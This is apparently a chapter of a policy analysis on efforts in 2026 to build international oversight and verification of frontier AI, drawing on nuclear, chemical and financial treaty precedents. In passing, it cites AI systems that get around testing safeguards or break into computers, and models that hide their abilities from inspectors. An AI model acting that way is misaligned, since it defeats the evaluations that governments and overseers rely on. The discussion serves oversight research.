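Supporters of a narrow agency expect governments to agree on preventing catastrophe even when they agree on little else about AI. Events in 2026 partly support this view, as governments with very different laws signed joint texts about loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. But the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, have not agreed to let anyone else check those models.

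### The September call for an international institution

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, gathered support for a short statement on frontier AI. The version in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. When the Dutch government published the statement on 22 September, 21 countries had signed.

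The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider founding an international body that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

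The suggested body would be narrow in subject. The leaders' examples are AI systems that get around testing safeguards, exploit software flaws and enter other people's computers. The leaders do not mention bias, consumer protection or what chatbots may say. The body's functions are less settled. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only helping national institutes to compare results. Writing standards goes beyond verification, but convening states is far weaker than the power to restrict a model's release that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. If governments had adopted OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking as a threshold, the body would have called a meeting about the Astra models, where governments would have had to decide what to do.

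The leaders also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but they gave that task to governments and regional organisations. That keeps the institution's job small but gives poorer countries less reason to join.

The signatories include Denmark, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. These governments would struggle to agree on rules about speech, so their agreement here is the best evidence that a narrow subject helps. But signing was also easy, because the text commits signatories only to exploring the idea, and few of them have a frontier developer to inspect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, points out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. An agency made up only of the signatories could not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic,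 Google or DeepSeek in their home countries.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has publicly proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, as Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them to act.

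### The American objection

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

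The next day France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc reported. The Council heard from Altman, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. The companies were still competing hard. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The meeting was a briefing, so the Council decided nothing.

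Trump's objection matters more to the case for a narrow agency than any disagreement over values. Removing speech, privacy and bias from the agency's remit would address a government's fear of foreign rules on its citizens' lives, but not its fear of losing its lead in AI. A narrow agency would concentrate on the handful of companies that Washington most wants to keep in front, so a broad forum that discussed bias would threaten that lead less.

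The American record on treaties also suggests that a president's approval might not be enough, since two-thirds of the Senate must consent. In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, by 74 votes to 26. Two years later it rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. That ban has never come into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and nine of them have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification. Its monitoring organisation operates anyway, and its sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. An AI treaty could likewise let its inspectors start work before every leading country had joined, but they would have no way to detect training runs across borders comparable to the seismic stations that detect explosions.

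### Paris and the G20

France followed the Council meeting with its own declaration on 9 November. The Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine state signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were among the countries missing in September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed.

The signatories agreed on much the same dangers as a narrow agency would cover, singling out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms would apply to models still in the laboratory, which the European Union's AI Act may not cover.

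The Paris text, however, is weaker on institutions than the September one. "Competent national authorities" would set the companies' safety standards and oversee them with help from independent evaluators. The signatories promised no international institution, only to consider whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing incident reports would help and what it should cover. They also declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

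Governments had not even settled on using the word "verification". The Dutch government lists it among the areas that need urgent results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which has only six state signatories, lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management but not verification.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. She also reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Without an agreed limit, an international inspector could verify only whether companies had kept their own promises.

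Britain will chair the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement there. The G20 includes all six countries that were missing from the September call, so it would be a better place to test their willingness than another meeting of supporters. But it works by consensus, so one country's refusal can strip an agreement of its substance, and it has no inspectors or legal powers of its own. It could set up a coordinating body without a treaty, as it did with the Financial Stability Board in 2009. Governments would accept such a body more easily than an inspectorate because it would have little power to compel them.

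### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have done more to talk to each other than to support an international institution. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement, and warned that rivalry would leave the talks vulnerable to suspicions about intent, access, verification and relative advantage.

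At the White House in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said the two governments also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

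The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated that he opposed global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi made a similar statement about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

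Nobody outside a command centre can see whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, so the new pledge will be very hard to check. Neither the pledge nor the alert channel gives either country access to the other's systems.

The United States also tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new limits would help test a fragile truce. This is awkward for designs such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which offers access to chips in return for accepting checks. China would have to believe that Washington would sell it the chips if it complied.

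| 2026 | Who agreed | What they agreed about checking |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | 86 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives, nothing binding |
| Call for Control, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | To explore an institution that could enable verification |
| White House meeting, September | United States and China | To warn each other of serious incidents |
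| Paris Declaration, November | Nine countries and several AI companies | National oversight and independent evaluators |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | United States and China | "Minimum guardrails", with no public method of checking |

The New Delhi text, which The Brussels Times covered in *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*, shows that the two powers will sign something broad if it requires nothing of them. Of the five, the September call is the most ambitious about institutions, and neither power signed it. Narrowing the subject seems to have made agreement easier among countries that would rarely be inspected.

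More hopefully, Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees the United States and China beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. Its evidence is statements by heads of leading laboratories, who do not decide whether to admit foreign inspectors. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. As the name suggests, each country could improve its own safeguards without waiting for a joint body, though it would learn little about whether the other had done so.

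### What the two powers could verify

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve authors from China and the West. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could make more cooperation possible, because each country would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims", and describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking those claims.

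The Shenzhen results show the need for checkable claims. An inspector cannot confirm a principle such as "humans should stay in control of AI", but could confirm that a developer ran an agreed hacking test before releasing a model and that the model failed it, if the inspector can trust the record of the test.

The table matches each approach with methods from the earlier discussion of thresholds. The examples and likely objections are inferences from the two governments' behavior, not positions either has announced.

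| Approach | Possible example | What a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Auditors read test records and question employees | Foreign officials inside a private laboratory |
| Proof-based | Agreed code on the developer's chips reveals only a test score | Relying on chips or software that the rival designed |
| Infrastructure-based | Meters and counters show how much computing a site has done | Any disclosure about military data centres |

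Shih and colleagues say that some of the methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable systems, which may require more ambitious measures. Preparing first is realistic, since neither government has yet accepted a limit for these methods to check.

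Past treaties give a better idea of what the two would refuse. Both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accept routine inspections of private chemical plants. But the American law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. In an AI treaty, the samples would be a model's weights or the full record of a dangerous test, and Washington would probably insist that both stay on American computers.

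In 2001 the United States abandoned negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would endanger secrets without catching violators. In 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Governments have accepted inspectors where the inspected activity was well defined and they saw little value in cheating. AI research is less well defined than those activities and harder to give up.

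### Why the nuclear bargain suited the great powers

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Both already had thousands of warheads, so a ban on new nuclear states did little to restrict them. Both also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including allies, and Moscow worried most about West Germany. The inspections that followed would take place mainly outside the two countries.

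An AI inspectorate would have to begin with inspections inside the two rivals, the United States and China. In the earlier example with invented scores, restraint could hold if each government feared an uncontrolled system more than it valued winning. Trump's remarks about keeping a lead suggest that he values winning highly. China also gives up less by calling for cooperation, as Xi has, than the United States would, because a common limit first constrains the country that is ahead.

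China's nuclear history suggests that a country behind in AI might accept limits only once it had caught up. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. By then China had long had a secure arsenal and a recognised place among the nuclear powers. If the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, inspectors would have far more places to watch by the time a country that waited to catch up accepted limits.

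Rival states have sometimes let each other's inspectors into their territory. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The total ban made checking simpler, because a single missile would prove a breach. Miotti's moratorium would have the same advantage, since it would ban all companies and countries from carrying out training runs above its upper threshold. But frontier models, unlike medium-range missiles, have hundreds of millions of civilian customers. The last treaty that allowed American and Russian inspectors to visit each other's nuclear bases expired in February 2026.

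### What the veto does to enforcement

An agency modelled on the IAEA would report violations to the Security Council. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, the countries an AI agency would inspect most closely, are both permanent members and could veto sanctions against themselves.

Suppose inspectors detect 80 per cent of breaches, the Council acts on half of the cases reported to it, and sanctions cost the offender $100 billion. A government without a veto would then face an expected cost of $40 billion for cheating (0.8 × 0.5 × $100 billion). A permanent member could veto sanctions, so its expected cost from the Council would be zero. Detecting every breach would raise the first government's expected cost to $50 billion but would not change the permanent member's.

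A veto in the UN Security Council can also remove the inspectors. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009, and the panel closed a few weeks later. A permanent AI agency with its own treaty and budget would be safer from a veto than a body that the Council has to renew.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed that it was legal. An AI treaty could include a similar procedure, but the United States and China would have to approve in advance automatic penalties that might apply to them, whereas the 2015 penalties applied to Iran.

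Restricting chip exports is another possible penalty, but it is just as uneven. American companies design the leading chips, so a threat to cut off supplies has little force against the United States, and China already faces a partial cut-off. Each power would mostly enforce the treaty by threatening to stop complying if the other broke it. That threat works only if a breach is detected, so verification would matter more, but a false alarm could also end the agreement.

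### What treaties achieve

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. They pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis. They concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance, which consistently worked.

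For treaties in other fields, including security, the environment and human rights, the study found that including a means of enforcement was the only choice open to negotiators that might improve the results. Successful treaties seemed to work by changing norms and expectations between governments rather than through slower legal processes.

This weakens the case for a body that only checks and reports. It supports adding a penalty, as Belfield and Trager and colleagues do with chips and market access. But it does not follow that a safety treaty with trade sanctions will work as well as a trade treaty. A trade treaty gives its members continuing benefits through cheaper goods and larger markets, whereas a ban on dangerous training runs requires governments to give something up, and sanctions can only make refusing more expensive.

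The review is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than about ordinary policy. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members for reasons unrelated to the treaty. When almost every country has joined, researchers have few non-members to compare with members. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, but researchers can't observe how many would have them without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

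Individual treaties can also do much better than the average. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified their destruction, which the United States completed in July 2023. Inspectors were good at confirming compliance by governments that wanted to comply, but the convention did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined.

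### How the FATF outgrew drug money

A government that accepts narrow inspections also has to consider whether their scope will grow over the next 20 years. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and its members have since expanded its mandate several times.

| Year | What the FATF's members added |
|---|---|
| 1990 | First 40 recommendations, aimed at drug money |
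| 1996 | Money from other serious crimes |
| 2001 | Terrorist financing |
| 2012 | Sanctions against financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2019 | Full standards for cryptocurrency businesses |

The expansion of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) from money laundering to terrorist financing can be seen as a sensible adaptation. Banks catch drug money by identifying their customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious payments, and the same checks can reveal money for terrorists. The FATF issued its special recommendations on terrorist financing about seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Negotiating a new institution would have taken years, and countries would have had to build another set of financial supervisors.

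Critics say the FATF grew without the consent of most of those it affects. It has about 40 members, but 206 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, so roughly a fifth of them set the rules for the rest. Parts of this expansion also caused harm outside the FATF's original subject. One recommendation described charities as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and several governments used the standards to justify restricting civil society groups. The FATF narrowed the recommendation in 2016 and revised it again in 2023.

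A country that joined an AI body like the FATF to stop biological weapons could later find the body's members adding conditions about disinformation or online speech and threatening its market access. The FATF could expand easily because it has no treaty, so its member governments only had to agree on new recommendations. A coordinating body created by the G20 would probably have the same flexibility. That would help it keep up with changes in AI but offer little protection to governments with no say in its decisions.

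### How the IAEA grew after Chornobyl and Iraq

After the Chornobyl accident in 1986, governments gave the IAEA more to do on safety, but not the power to carry out compulsory safety inspections. The agency began relaying notices of nuclear accidents and requests for emergency help, and later supported the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require stronger protection against releases of radiation, including at existing plants where practicable. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the parties adopted a declaration with no legal force instead.

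After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA expanded its original job of inspection. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it declared, and some of the secret work took place at a site they visited regularly. The agency responded by looking for things governments had not declared. From 1995 its inspectors wiped surfaces in nuclear plants and tested the dust, which can reveal uranium enriched to undeclared levels. In 1997 the board approved the model for the additional protocol, under which governments report much more about their nuclear industry and inspectors can ask to visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

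Supporters say the protocol fixed a weakness in the original inspections. States had already promised not to divert nuclear material to weapons, but inspectors who checked only declared stock could not tell whether a state was keeping that promise. Some governments without nuclear weapons say the protocol changed the terms. They had accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful technology and progress on disarmament, and now they faced more inspections while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Brazil has refused the protocol partly for this reason.

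Governments limited the expansion of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections by making the Additional Protocol voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, so most of the world has accepted the wider inspections, but the states that raise the most concern can stay out. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021.

An AI agency would face pressure both to cover more issues and to inspect more deeply. After a public scandal over chatbots and children, governments might ask the only international AI inspectors they had to investigate that too. A treaty could help resist this pressure by listing the agency's obligations and requiring each country's consent to any new one. Pressure for deeper inspections would be harder to resist, because falling compute requirements and models that hide their abilities would make the original checks less reliable. If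 the consent rule also applied to deeper inspections, the United States or China could refuse them, and the agency might continue to confirm declarations that no longer covered the dangerous work.
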